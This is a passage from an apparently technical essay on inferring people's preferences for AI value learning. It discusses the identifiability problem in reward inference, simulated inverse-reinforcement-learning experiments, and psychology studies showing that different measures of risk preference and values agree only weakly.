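To exclude this, the observer needs an anchor, an assumption that connects one channel directly to what people want. For example, the observer could assume that people answer a casual question about drinks sincerely more often than not. Value 1 then stands for liking tea. Since the same variable also underlies people's choices from the trays, the observer can conclude that people usually take the drink they like and doesn't have to assume it separately.

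An anchor can also reveal that a channel means the opposite of what an observer would expect. Suppose shy teenagers sit as far as possible from the classmate they fancy but write about that classmate in their diaries. An observer who assumed only that the diaries were sincere would learn that sitting far away indicates a crush, while one who assumed that people sit near those they like would get every crush wrong.

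The anchor doesn't have to be very reliable. If people of both tastes answered truthfully only six times in ten, the observer would need more answers to learn each person's taste, but tea-lovers would still name tea more often than coffee. The observer can't learn from the answers, however, that they are true more often than false.

Things other than statements can also serve as an anchor. In the escamoles example, the diner treats an enjoyable taste as evidence that the dish is good, which fixes the sign of the diner's updates. A diner who took enjoyment as evidence against a dish could make the same updates with every sign reversed.

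Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar labeling problem in communication. Even if two agents have equivalent natural latents, they still have to work out which words refer to which latents. This may take few examples. Babies learn new words from only a handful, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. An observer who had already found the right latents might likewise need only a few anchors. But nobody can point to Marta's preference the way a parent teaching the word "dog" can point to a dog.

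### More than one taste

One anchor is enough for a two-valued taste because there are only two ways to label it. In general, a latent with n values has n! labelings. If people can rank tea, coffee and water in any order, there are six rankings and 720 ways to match them to six unlabeled types of people. With no other assumptions, the observer would need five anchors, each a sincere ranking from someone of a different type. The sixth type's ranking would follow by elimination.

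Assumptions about the structure of preferences can greatly reduce this number. For example, if a person's choice between two drinks depends only on which one they like better, then for each pair of drinks, people either take the one they like better or take the other. There are three pairs, so only 2³ = 8 possibilities remain.

Assume that everyone's preferences form a ranking, and that the observed choices include all six possible orders. Someone who always takes tea over water, water over coffee and tea over coffee appears to rank tea first, water second and coffee third. If the observer reversed only the comparison of tea with coffee, this person would prefer coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, which is a cycle and not a ranking. Reversing any one or two of the pairs produces a cycle for somebody. The observer must therefore reverse all three pairs or none, and a single anchor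 decides which. The argument extends to any number of drinks because it applies to every set of three.

A ranking doesn't include how much more Marta likes tea than coffee. If the latent variable is graded, the observer can stretch its scale unevenly without losing information, so an anchor that fixes the scale's direction doesn't fix the distances along it. The observer could measure those distances by offering people gambles between drinks, but would then need an assumption about how people treat risk.

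Preferences in separate areas of life have separate directions. If people have ten unrelated yes-or-no tastes, in drinks, music, holidays and so on, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of directions. Knowing that Marta likes tea settles only one of the ten directions. Assuming that people are mostly sincere about what they like settles all ten, but this is a stronger assumption, because someone might be honest about tea and not about opera.

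### What remains of the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds logically, because every reward function fits every policy. The observer excluded some reward functions only by choosing the channels, assuming that their distortions were independent, and assuming that one channel tended to indicate what the person prefers rather than the opposite. These are normative assumptions, and adding the person's statements to the data doesn't remove the need for them.

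Armstrong and Mindermann also distrust conditions that people introduce just to escape the theorem. They remark that most proposals they had heard for making the planner and reward about equally complex came from a desire to get around the result, not from a principled understanding of planners and rewards. The natural latent conditions have an independent purpose, since they guarantee that different modelers can translate one another's latents. But that guarantee doesn't concern what a person wants, and in the office with the trays, half of the information it protected was about a habit.

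But the strength of the required assumptions matters to someone trying to find out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and they see many possibilities to explore in between. Assuming independent distortions is one of them. An observer with one channel has to describe each bias in detail, but an observer with two channels whose distortions are independent can remove a bias without knowing what it is or how strong it is. In the office, for example, the observer never had to discover that some people reach left.

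This does reduce what the observer must assume, but it is hard to say by how much. The direction of a two-valued taste takes only one bit to specify. The assumption that distortions are independent is short to state, but it covers every distorting influence, including ones nobody has thought of. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* guesses that we probably need only a few assumptions, but "maybe more than some optimists in this area believe".

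A false assumption can also be worse than admitted ignorance. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of a person's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. At the tea company, employees' orders and remarks agree perfectly. A machine that relied on them would, with high confidence, serve tea to every employee who seemed to like it, even though a third of those employees would rather have coffee.

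## Experiments with simulated agents whose preferences are known

A researcher who simulates an agent writes both its reward function and its planner, so they can compare an inferred reward function with the true one. The researcher records what the agent does and runs an inference method on the record alone. To score how useful the inferred reward function is, the researcher usually works out the best behavior for it and calculates how much of the true reward that behavior would collect.

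### Learning a bias instead of assuming it

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could use behavior to learn both an agent's reward and how the agent plans. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who attributed this to impatience, rather than to people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

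The simulated agents, called demonstrators, moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards, and they sometimes slipped sideways when they took a step. One demonstrator planned optimally and five had biases. The naive hyperbolic discounter stopped at small rewards on the way to large ones, and the sophisticated one took long detours to avoid temptation. The myopic demonstrator saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by softmax, making twelve demonstrators in all.

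The program represented the planner as a neural network that turned a map and a reward function into a policy. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid. That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed twin, so they also helped the program in one of two ways. In one version, they gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 grids, and it learned the planner from those before inferring the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no true rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent. The program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

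The table gives the percentage of the available reward that each method recovered. The first two methods used the same kind of network but trained it on a standard assumption about the planner.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume softmax | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, near-optimal start | Learn, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
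| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Softmax, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Softmax, naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |

The learned planners have the best averages, but mostly because they could handle noise. For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimal planning scored 86.6% on average, the same as learning the planner from known rewards. An observer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and assumed softmax planning for those and optimal planning for the rest, would have averaged 85.7% over all twelve, close to the 86.4% for the planner learned from a near-optimal start. Shah and colleagues suggest that the biases did little damage because the program could do well by finding the best square, which a biased demonstrator still reveals by eventually reaching it. Learning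 from known rewards helped most with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scored nearly 99%, compared with about 76% for the softmax assumption.

Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners on all five noiseless biased demonstrators, even though those demonstrators did not plan optimally. But it scored only 8.7% on two of the noisy ones.

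### Why more tasks were not enough

Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, 8,000 grids were almost useless. More grids couldn't have ruled out the reversed twin, but the program's failure went beyond getting the sign wrong. If it had found the right rewards with a random sign, some runs would have scored near 90% and others far below zero. Instead, the scores stayed fairly close to zero. The average was also 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrator's behavior.

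Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better than any other method, getting 72.4% right in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the moves, the fewest of any method. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. A researcher who chose between these two methods by their predictions would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

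Later work has continued to use known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a planner, using examples for which the rewards are known. The program's performance improves smoothly with more examples. To apply this method to Marta, a researcher would need examples of people whose tastes are already known. Other researchers still model specific biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with limited attention and notes that agents trained without regard to human biases do poorly when they must cooperate with people.

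### How people compare two pieces of behavior

An observer can also show someone two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. The observer then needs a model of how people make such judgments, and most researchers have assumed that people favor the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead favor the clip with less regret. If chance plays no part in what happens, a clip's regret is

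V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that someone could still collect from that point on. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in the first clip, and in the second a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, because the crash hasn't happened yet, but it has much more regret.

Knox and colleagues prove that if someone judges by regret and compares every possible pair of clips, the judgments reveal which actions are optimal in every situation. Clips containing only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the person prefers the optimal clips. The proof assumes that people favor less regret over more, which rules out the reversed twin, who favors more.

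The sum-of-rewards model has no such guarantee. Consider a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10, and a safe option worth 0. Someone who judges clips by their rewards and makes no mistakes will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. The model can also fail on tasks that can end early. If each step subtracts 1 point, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect any comparison between clips of equal length, but the best plan is then to avoid reaching the goal.

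On the other hand, judgments based on the sum of rewards can reveal things that judgments based on regret can't. Marta behaved identically outside the café under reward functions A and B, although tea was worth 5 under A and −5 under B, and going home was worth 0 under both. Suppose she compares a clip of herself ordering tea with one of herself going home. If she judges by the rewards in the clips, she will choose the tea under A and going home under B, so the observer can learn from her answer which reward function is right. If she judges by regret, she will choose the tea under both, because ordering tea is the best she can do inside the café, while going home gives up 3.5 points.

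*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about rewards than demonstrations or corrections do, because people can compare any two courses of behavior, including ones that start in different situations. The proof assumes that people judge by the rewards in the behavior they are shown. If Marta judges by regret instead, comparisons lose this advantage.

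Knox and colleagues tested both models on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks. They generated judgments with each model, then used the same model to learn a reward function from those judgments. The regret model led to near-optimal behavior in more of the tasks, no matter how many judgments they used.

They also collected 1,812 judgments from 50 people about a van that had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. The regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57 and the sum-of-rewards model 0.62, while guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the models assigned a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively, to the answers people chose. The regret model therefore fits these people's judgments somewhat better, but neither model predicts individual judgments well. Both models still led to near-optimal behavior when they learned from large sets of the judgments, and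 the regret model did so more often with small sets.

Knox and colleagues had told these people what each outcome was worth in dollars, so they weren't expressing tastes of their own. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, reasoning that this person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. The rule was sensible, but it meant that nobody with reversed preferences could appear in the results.

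### Several kinds of evidence in one inference

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of evidence about a person's wants as a choice. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, and someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have said something else. The observer works out the alternatives and the behavior each would have led to, and assumes that the person chose among them by softmax, where a larger β makes better alternatives more likely to be chosen. A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose the worst alternative, but the methods built on this model allow only positive values of β.

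To combine several pieces of evidence, written c1, c2 and so on, the observer multiplies their probabilities:

P(c1, c2, … | R) = P(c1 | R) × P(c2 | R) × …

Each kind of evidence can have its own β. The formula is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is known. This is the mediation condition from natural latent theory, with the reward function as the latent. Jeon and colleagues assume that this condition holds, but in natural latent theory it is something to check.

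In one experiment with simulated people, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function quickly but then stopped helping, while comparisons narrowed it down more slowly but further. Using both was fast and also narrowed it down further than demonstrations alone. The simulated people never made mistakes.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when people make mistakes, and make more in some channels than in others. Many methods set β to 1 for every channel. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it separately for each channel by giving people known reward functions to pursue and seeing how often they made mistakes.

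Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If people order the drink they prefer only six times in ten, seeing Marta order coffee once should raise the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 60%. An observer who thinks people order their preferred drink 99 times in 100 would raise it to 99%.

A fitted noise level helped even with some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behavior and 1 is no better than random. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of an experience, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, with margins of error of about 0.1. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. It could also fail when softmax fitted the behavior well,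 because many different reward functions fitted extremely short-sighted behavior about equally well.

Separate noise levels also changed which questions were worth asking. Even when people were equally reliable in every channel, demonstrations were most informative if people were highly reliable, and comparisons were if people were careless. So the rule of starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons, which Jeon and colleagues' results supported, doesn't always hold. In a study of seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slip. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations but not those from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of evidence to ask for.

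Using separate noise levels improves recovery, at least when someone can measure them. Ghosal and colleagues measured them by giving people a reward function and assuming they would adopt it. But Marta might choose drinks more carefully for a researcher's imaginary customer than for herself, so a noise level measured this way might not fit her own choices.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Combining more kinds of evidence doesn't always give better results. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions, in ten environments. They learned a reward function from each kind and averaged the six. In a simulated running task, the average did as well as the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

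In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead inferred a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals together, much as Jeon and colleagues had proposed. They scored the resulting behavior on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of evidence, scores in six environments ranged from 93.5 to 100. In one grid environment, joint inference scored 95.3, compared with 47.3 for averaging reward functions learned separately. In a simulated moon landing, however, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all four kinds of evidence.

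Part of this success came from having more evidence in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of evidence fixed, combinations of different kinds matched or beat the best single kind in the more complex control tasks. In the grids, a single informative kind often did better than a mixture.

The inferred rewards were less accurate than one would expect from these scores. Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between the inferred and true reward functions in the three grid environments. This distance ignores differences due to potential shaping, and runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for exact opposites, with unrelated functions at about 0.7. With all four kinds of evidence, the distances were 0.38, 0.48 and 0.52, although the behavior scored 95 or more in all three environments. Metz and colleagues likewise found only a weak relation between the accuracy of a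 learned reward and the performance of an agent trained on it. An agent can succeed at a task with a reward function that is wrong about much of what the simulated person wants, as long as the errors don't affect that task.

Baur and colleagues also made one kind of evidence noisier than the program assumed. The program kept at least 90% of its usual score when the noisy evidence was comparisons, ratings or stop signals, because the other kinds made up for it, but only 38% to 50% when the noisy evidence was demonstrations.

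### Distortions that the experimenter chose

In these experiments, each corruption affected only its own channel. The same was true of the office workers' habit of reaching for the left-hand cup, and a second channel solved that problem. Simulators usually use the true reward to generate each kind of evidence separately, so the channels' errors are independent unless the experimenter adds a shared distortion.

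The experimenter also chooses the simulated agent's biases, and usually picks ones with a short formula. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors are simple random noise and recommend fitting them to measurements of people. Baur and colleagues say that real human feedback may contain systematic biases and judgments that depend on context. A simulated agent has exactly one reward function because the experimenter wrote it, so recovering that function can't show that a real person has a single stable set of preferences.

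The tea company illustrates how much the independence assumption could matter. Employees there who prefer tea are twice as likely to order it as those who prefer coffee. A program that treated five orders and five remarks as independent would double the odds ten times, from 1:1 to 1,024:1, and put the probability that the employee prefers tea at 99.9%, when the correct figure is still two thirds.

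## Whether different measures of one person's preferences agree

Researchers can test for redundancy in people directly by measuring the same preference in several ways and checking how well one measurement predicts another. They can't compare a person's apparent preferences with a true reward function, as they can with a simulated agent. Many of the largest studies concern appetite for risk, because psychologists, economists and doctors have each developed their own ways of measuring it.

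### From correlations to bits

Most of these studies report agreement as a correlation, r, which is 1 if two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the information they share, in bits, is

I = −½ log2(1 − r²).

A correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.07 bits of information, and 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits. Someone who scores above average on one measure will also score above average on the other 60% of the time if the correlation is 0.3 and 86% of the time if it is 0.9, compared with 50% by chance.

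This shared information limits how much a redundant latent can contain. If each of two measures determines a latent to within some uncertainty, the latent's entropy can't exceed the information the measures share plus those two uncertainties. A yes-or-no preference that divides people evenly has an entropy of one bit. If a questionnaire and a task correlate at 0.3, the uncertainties they leave about that preference must add up to at least 0.93 bits, so the worse measure leaves nearly half a bit. A low correlation therefore rules out any redundant latent that carries much information, unless the measures are related in some way that the correlation misses, although a high correlation doesn't prove that a natural latent exists.

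Two measures could meet psychologists' accepted standard for agreement and still be far from redundant. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites two rules of thumb, that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, and that a measure should correlate at about 0.8 with itself when people repeat it. These correlations correspond to 0.21 and 0.74 bits of shared information.

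### Questionnaires, tasks and cigarettes

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a daylong series of tests that produced 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from participants' answers to questions such as whether they generally take risks or avoid them. Nine came from tasks, mostly played for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The other eight came from participants' reports of actual risky activities, such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants took all the tests again.

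The table gives the average correlations, with the information that each would represent.

| Comparison | Correlation | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaire measures | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Two reports of activities | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Two task measures | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Questionnaire and reported activities | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Questionnaire and task | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Reported activities and task | 0.03 | 0.001 |
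| Same questionnaire measure, six months apart | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Same report of activities, six months apart | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Same task measure, six months apart | 0.46 | 0.17 |

A person's answers to a questionnaire predict their answers six months later fairly well, but they predict almost nothing about what the person will do in a gambling task. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants from most to least daring on each measure, in case the relation wasn't linear. The rankings from different tasks agreed barely more than random rankings would.

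The measures covered different areas of life, which explains some of the disagreement, since somebody who drives fast may invest cautiously. But the tasks were nearly all about money and still agreed with each other less than the questionnaires did.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined long-running surveys covering 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Questionnaire measures correlated with one another at 0.41 and task measures at 0.20, while correlations between different types of measure were about 0.1 or lower.

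The pattern extends beyond risk. *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait* (Huang, Luan and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 1,676 people who completed 48 measures of impulsivity. The correlations between questionnaires and tasks were again weak, many close to zero. *Stability of experimental and survey measures of risk, time, and social preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) follows people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their behavior in experiments about risk, patience and social preferences wasn't.

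### Are the tasks just noisy?

A noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything, even a perfect measure of the same preference. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated each type of measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for reported activities and only 0.25 for tasks. If errors are independent, the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.39 for a questionnaire and a task.

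The observed correlation of about 0.1 is well below 0.39, the highest that noise would allow. Dividing 0.1 by 0.39 gives a rough estimate of 0.26 for the correlation without noise, which is still only 0.05 bits of information. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. When Frey and colleagues corrected their own correlations for noise, the gap between tasks and the other measures remained. So noise explains some of the disagreement between measures, but probably not most of it.

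A person might also have one attitude to risk but use different strategies in different tasks. *The risk elicitation puzzle*, a companion paper by Andreas Pedroni and colleagues, tested this by fitting models of decision-making to the task data from Basel and Berlin. If so, the models' parameters for risk attitude should have agreed across tasks even where the raw scores didn't. According to a summary from the University of Basel, people's strategies differed a lot but not very systematically, and even the parameters agreed poorly. Ralph Hertwig, who worked on both papers, concluded in a press release published by the German science news service idw that the tasks don't seem to assess risk preference across situations.

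*Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) reports a paid experiment that measured risk aversion, prudence and temperance in 658 adolescents. Prudence is, roughly, a tendency to save when the future is uncertain, and temperance is a reluctance to add one risk to another. Both were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive behavior and handling of money, and leaving them out gave misleading results about risk preferences. Some of the earlier disagreement between measures may therefore come from treating several preferences as one.

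The errors in people's choices are also less random than the correction for noise assumes. In *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026) estimated preferences and errors separately. Psychological traits had little direct effect on preferences but a strong effect on how noisily people chose and how often they guessed. A person's errors also persisted from one choice to another. Suppose most people prefer the safe option in a series of gambles, but Marta guesses because she doesn't understand the instructions. She will take the risky option about half the time and look bold. If she guesses again six months later, she will look bold again, and the task will seem reliable.

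### Choosing and pricing

People can rank two bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them, though the two measures look almost equivalent. Researchers offer people a safer bet with a good chance of a moderate prize and a riskier bet with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these "preference reversals" in 1971, and many psychologists have taken them to mean that people have no stable preferences between such bets and instead construct preferences that depend on how the question is asked.

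*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person's choices and prices can disagree even when their preference is stable. For example, a group of people might all have the same stable, slight preference for the safer bet. If they choose it 80% of the time but, because pricing is harder, their prices favor it only 60% of the time, choices and prices will disagree for many of them. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a stable preference implies only that each person's two percentages are on the same side of 50%.

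O'Donoghue's team applied this idea to 747 experiments. In over 70% of them, people favored the safer option more often when choosing between options than when pricing them, as earlier researchers had found. But even under their strongest assumptions about errors, the team could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments from the older literature and 12% of those from two recent studies.

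In the two recent studies, the same people both made choices and gave prices, which allowed stricter tests. Suppose the average person values a lottery at $15, and Marta prices it at $10. Her price is probably a little less than the lottery is worth to her, since unusually low prices are more likely to contain a downward error. So if she chooses between the lottery and $10 in cash, she should take the lottery more often than not. In situations like this, people took the safer option 55% of the time. When O'Donoghue and colleagues also assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments.

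That is strong evidence against either perfectly stable preferences or the assumptions about errors, but the test can't distinguish between the two. People looked more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and when pricing in the other half, depending partly on the kind of lottery. In 414 of the 424 experiments in these studies, people who chose the safer option also tended to price it more favorably. So each format seems to distort the answer in its own way, but the two share some information about the person.

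### Values in questionnaires and in people's own words

Risk is a narrow subject, and people might be more consistent about what matters most to them. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people to complete the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire that scores ten values such as tradition, achievement and benevolence. They also wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together into themes, with 16 in the essays about values, including religion and honesty, and 27 in the essays about behavior, including chores and gaming.

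The questionnaire and the essays agreed only weakly. People who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition, for example, but most pairs of themes and scores had a correlation below 0.1, or less than 0.01 bits of mutual information. One participant wrote about working hard and making money honestly, and used words about work over four times as often as average. But their questionnaire score for achievement was almost exactly their own average across all items.

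The essays about values were also better than the questionnaire at predicting what people said they had done. They correlated at 0.1 or higher with 14 of the 27 behavior themes, compared with 6 for the questionnaire. Boyd and colleagues found a similar advantage in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, of whom 1,260 had completed the questionnaire.

Boyd's team concludes that asking people to write about what is important to them, in their own words, is more informative than giving them a questionnaire. But the comparison favored the essays, because the team measured behavior by counting words in other things the same person had written. Someone with a wide vocabulary, or a habit of writing about family, would show it in both. In the Facebook data, the scores for values and for behavior came from the same posts, although the team removed words that appeared in both sets of themes.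 Comparing the essays and the questionnaire with a record of what people did would have been a fairer test.

A later dictionary for detecting values in text matched questionnaires somewhat better. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues found correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between the dictionary's scores and people's own ratings for seven of the ten values. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 0.13 bits of mutual information.

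### Preferences constructed on the spot

If people work out what they want only when someone asks, different questions will produce different answers. In the earlier example, which comes from a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, people offered different prices after thinking about their social security numbers. Although this irrelevant number affected their prices, nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Other economists who repeated the experiment with ordinary goods found much weaker effects. Even if the original effect is typical, it suggests that a person can have a fairly stable ranking of goods without a stable sense of what each is worth.

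Choice blindness is harder to reconcile with stable preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People didn't notice most swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In later experiments, people who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to prefer that face when they chose again.

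That later result is a problem for mediation as well as redundancy. If a waiter brings Marta coffee and insists that she ordered it, and she orders coffee next time because she remembers liking it, the first occasion has directly affected the second, as it did when the barista remembered her usual order.

Defenders of stable preferences reply that a single answer reflects the moment, and that the influences of the moment cancel out over many answers. If one measurement has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k measurements has reliability

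kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A typical gambling task has a reliability of 0.25, and giving it ten times would raise the reliability to 0.77. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when they built an impulsivity questionnaire from the best items in ten older questionnaires. Scores taken three months apart correlated at over 0.75 with 10 items and at 0.85 with 50 items.

This reply works well against anchoring, since an irrelevant number is as likely to push a price up as down. It works less well against choice blindness, because one mistake can affect the next choice. And averaging can't make two measures agree if each is stable but measures something different. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, that score was hardly more stable than the separate tasks.

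### General factors as candidate latents

Psychologists have long used hidden variables to explain why test scores correlate, and their methods correspond closely to the natural latent conditions. Frey and colleagues used what psychologists call a bifactor model, which in simplified form is

X_i = a_i R + b_i F_i + e_i.

X_i is a person's score on measure i, R is a general factor that can affect every measure, F_i is a specific factor that affects only some of them, and e_i is error. The weights a_i and b_i determine how strongly each factor affects the score. Under the model's assumption that the errors are independent, the scores are independent once the factors are known. Psychologists call this local independence, and it is the same condition as mediation.

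R looks like a promising natural latent for appetite for risk. Scores on R taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, or 0.92 bits of mutual information, well above the average for any type of single measure. The full set of tests therefore reveals nearly the same thing about R on both occasions.

R does much worse across measures. All the factors together explained 31% of the variation in scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. A measure that shares 19% of its variation with R provides only 0.15 bits of information about R, and most of the tasks provided almost none. R doesn't mediate either, because some groups of measures, such as those of drinking and smoking, still share variation once R is known. Adding the specific factors helps with mediation, but each one appears in only a few measures, so the combination is even less redundant than R alone.

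R is therefore close to redundant if the observables are two sessions of the whole battery, but not if they are its separate measures. Similarly, the die's bias is clear from 999 rolls but hardly detectable from one.

The model also doesn't determine whether a higher R means more or less risk-taking, because reversing the sign of R and of all its weights gives exactly the same fit. Frey and colleagues set the direction by coding nearly all the measures so that a higher score meant more risk-taking. This choice is sensible, but they couldn't have inferred it from the correlations.

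### Shared distortions

Self-reports might agree because they share a distortion. Someone who likes to think of himself as daring may say so on every questionnaire and exaggerate how much he drinks. Psychologists call such a distortion a method effect. R comes almost entirely from self-reports, so a method effect would make it partly a measure of self-image.

Ratings by other people provide another check. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsivity in which people's own ratings correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by others who knew them, while tasks correlated with those ratings at only about 0.1. Agreement between Marta and a friend is better evidence than agreement between two questionnaires that Marta fills in herself, but it isn't fully independent, since Marta may have told her friend how daring she is. *Multiple dimensions of reward-sensitivity and cognitive control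 relate to psychopathology* removed the differences due to who was doing the rating and found that questionnaires and tasks still formed separate factors.

Even if R reflects something real about how people behave, it may not be a preference. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. A general liking for risk predicted their answers on its own, but it added nothing once the analysis included impulsivity, thrill-seeking, gender and attitudes to specific risks. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor. The general measure may have added nothing partly because the others already measured some of the same things.

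But impulsivity means acting without forethought, so it belongs to the planner, not the reward function. A man who keeps getting into danger because he doesn't stop to think may not want danger at all. In Basel and Berlin, three of the questionnaire scores that went into R measured impulsivity. A variable that many kinds of behavior share can combine what people want with how they act, as with the office workers who reached for the left-hand cup.

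### Correlations without a common cause

A general factor needn't cause anything. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that scores on intelligence tests could all correlate even if no general intelligence existed. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Psychologists have since built similar network models of mental disorders, in which insomnia causes tiredness, which causes poor concentration, without an underlying illness causing all three.

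Preferences could work the same way. Perhaps Marta first bought tea because it was on sale, then got a teapot as a present, made friends with other tea-drinkers and began telling people she loved tea, with each step encouraging the next. If such links are strong enough, nearly everyone will end up with all of these habits or none. A person's group would then be an excellent natural latent, because any one habit would reveal it and it would explain nearly all of the correlation among the habits. But it would summarize the habits rather than being a liking that existed before them and caused them.

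The natural latent conditions concern only probabilities, so they can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters when acting on the result. Taking away Marta's teapot won't change her liking for tea if that single liking causes all the habits, but it might if the habits form a network.

Some scores are designed as summaries. Asp and colleagues describe their total for everyday risks as a formative measure, meaning that the parts define the total and need not share a cause. A heavy smoker who never gambles can have the same total as a gambler who never smokes. Low agreement among the parts therefore doesn't mean the measure is bad, but the total isn't a latent variable that each part reveals.

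### Differences between people and wants within one

Nearly all of these correlations compare people with one another, so they show whether people who are more daring than others on one measure are also more daring on a second. A variable that captures such differences between people may not describe anything inside a particular person.

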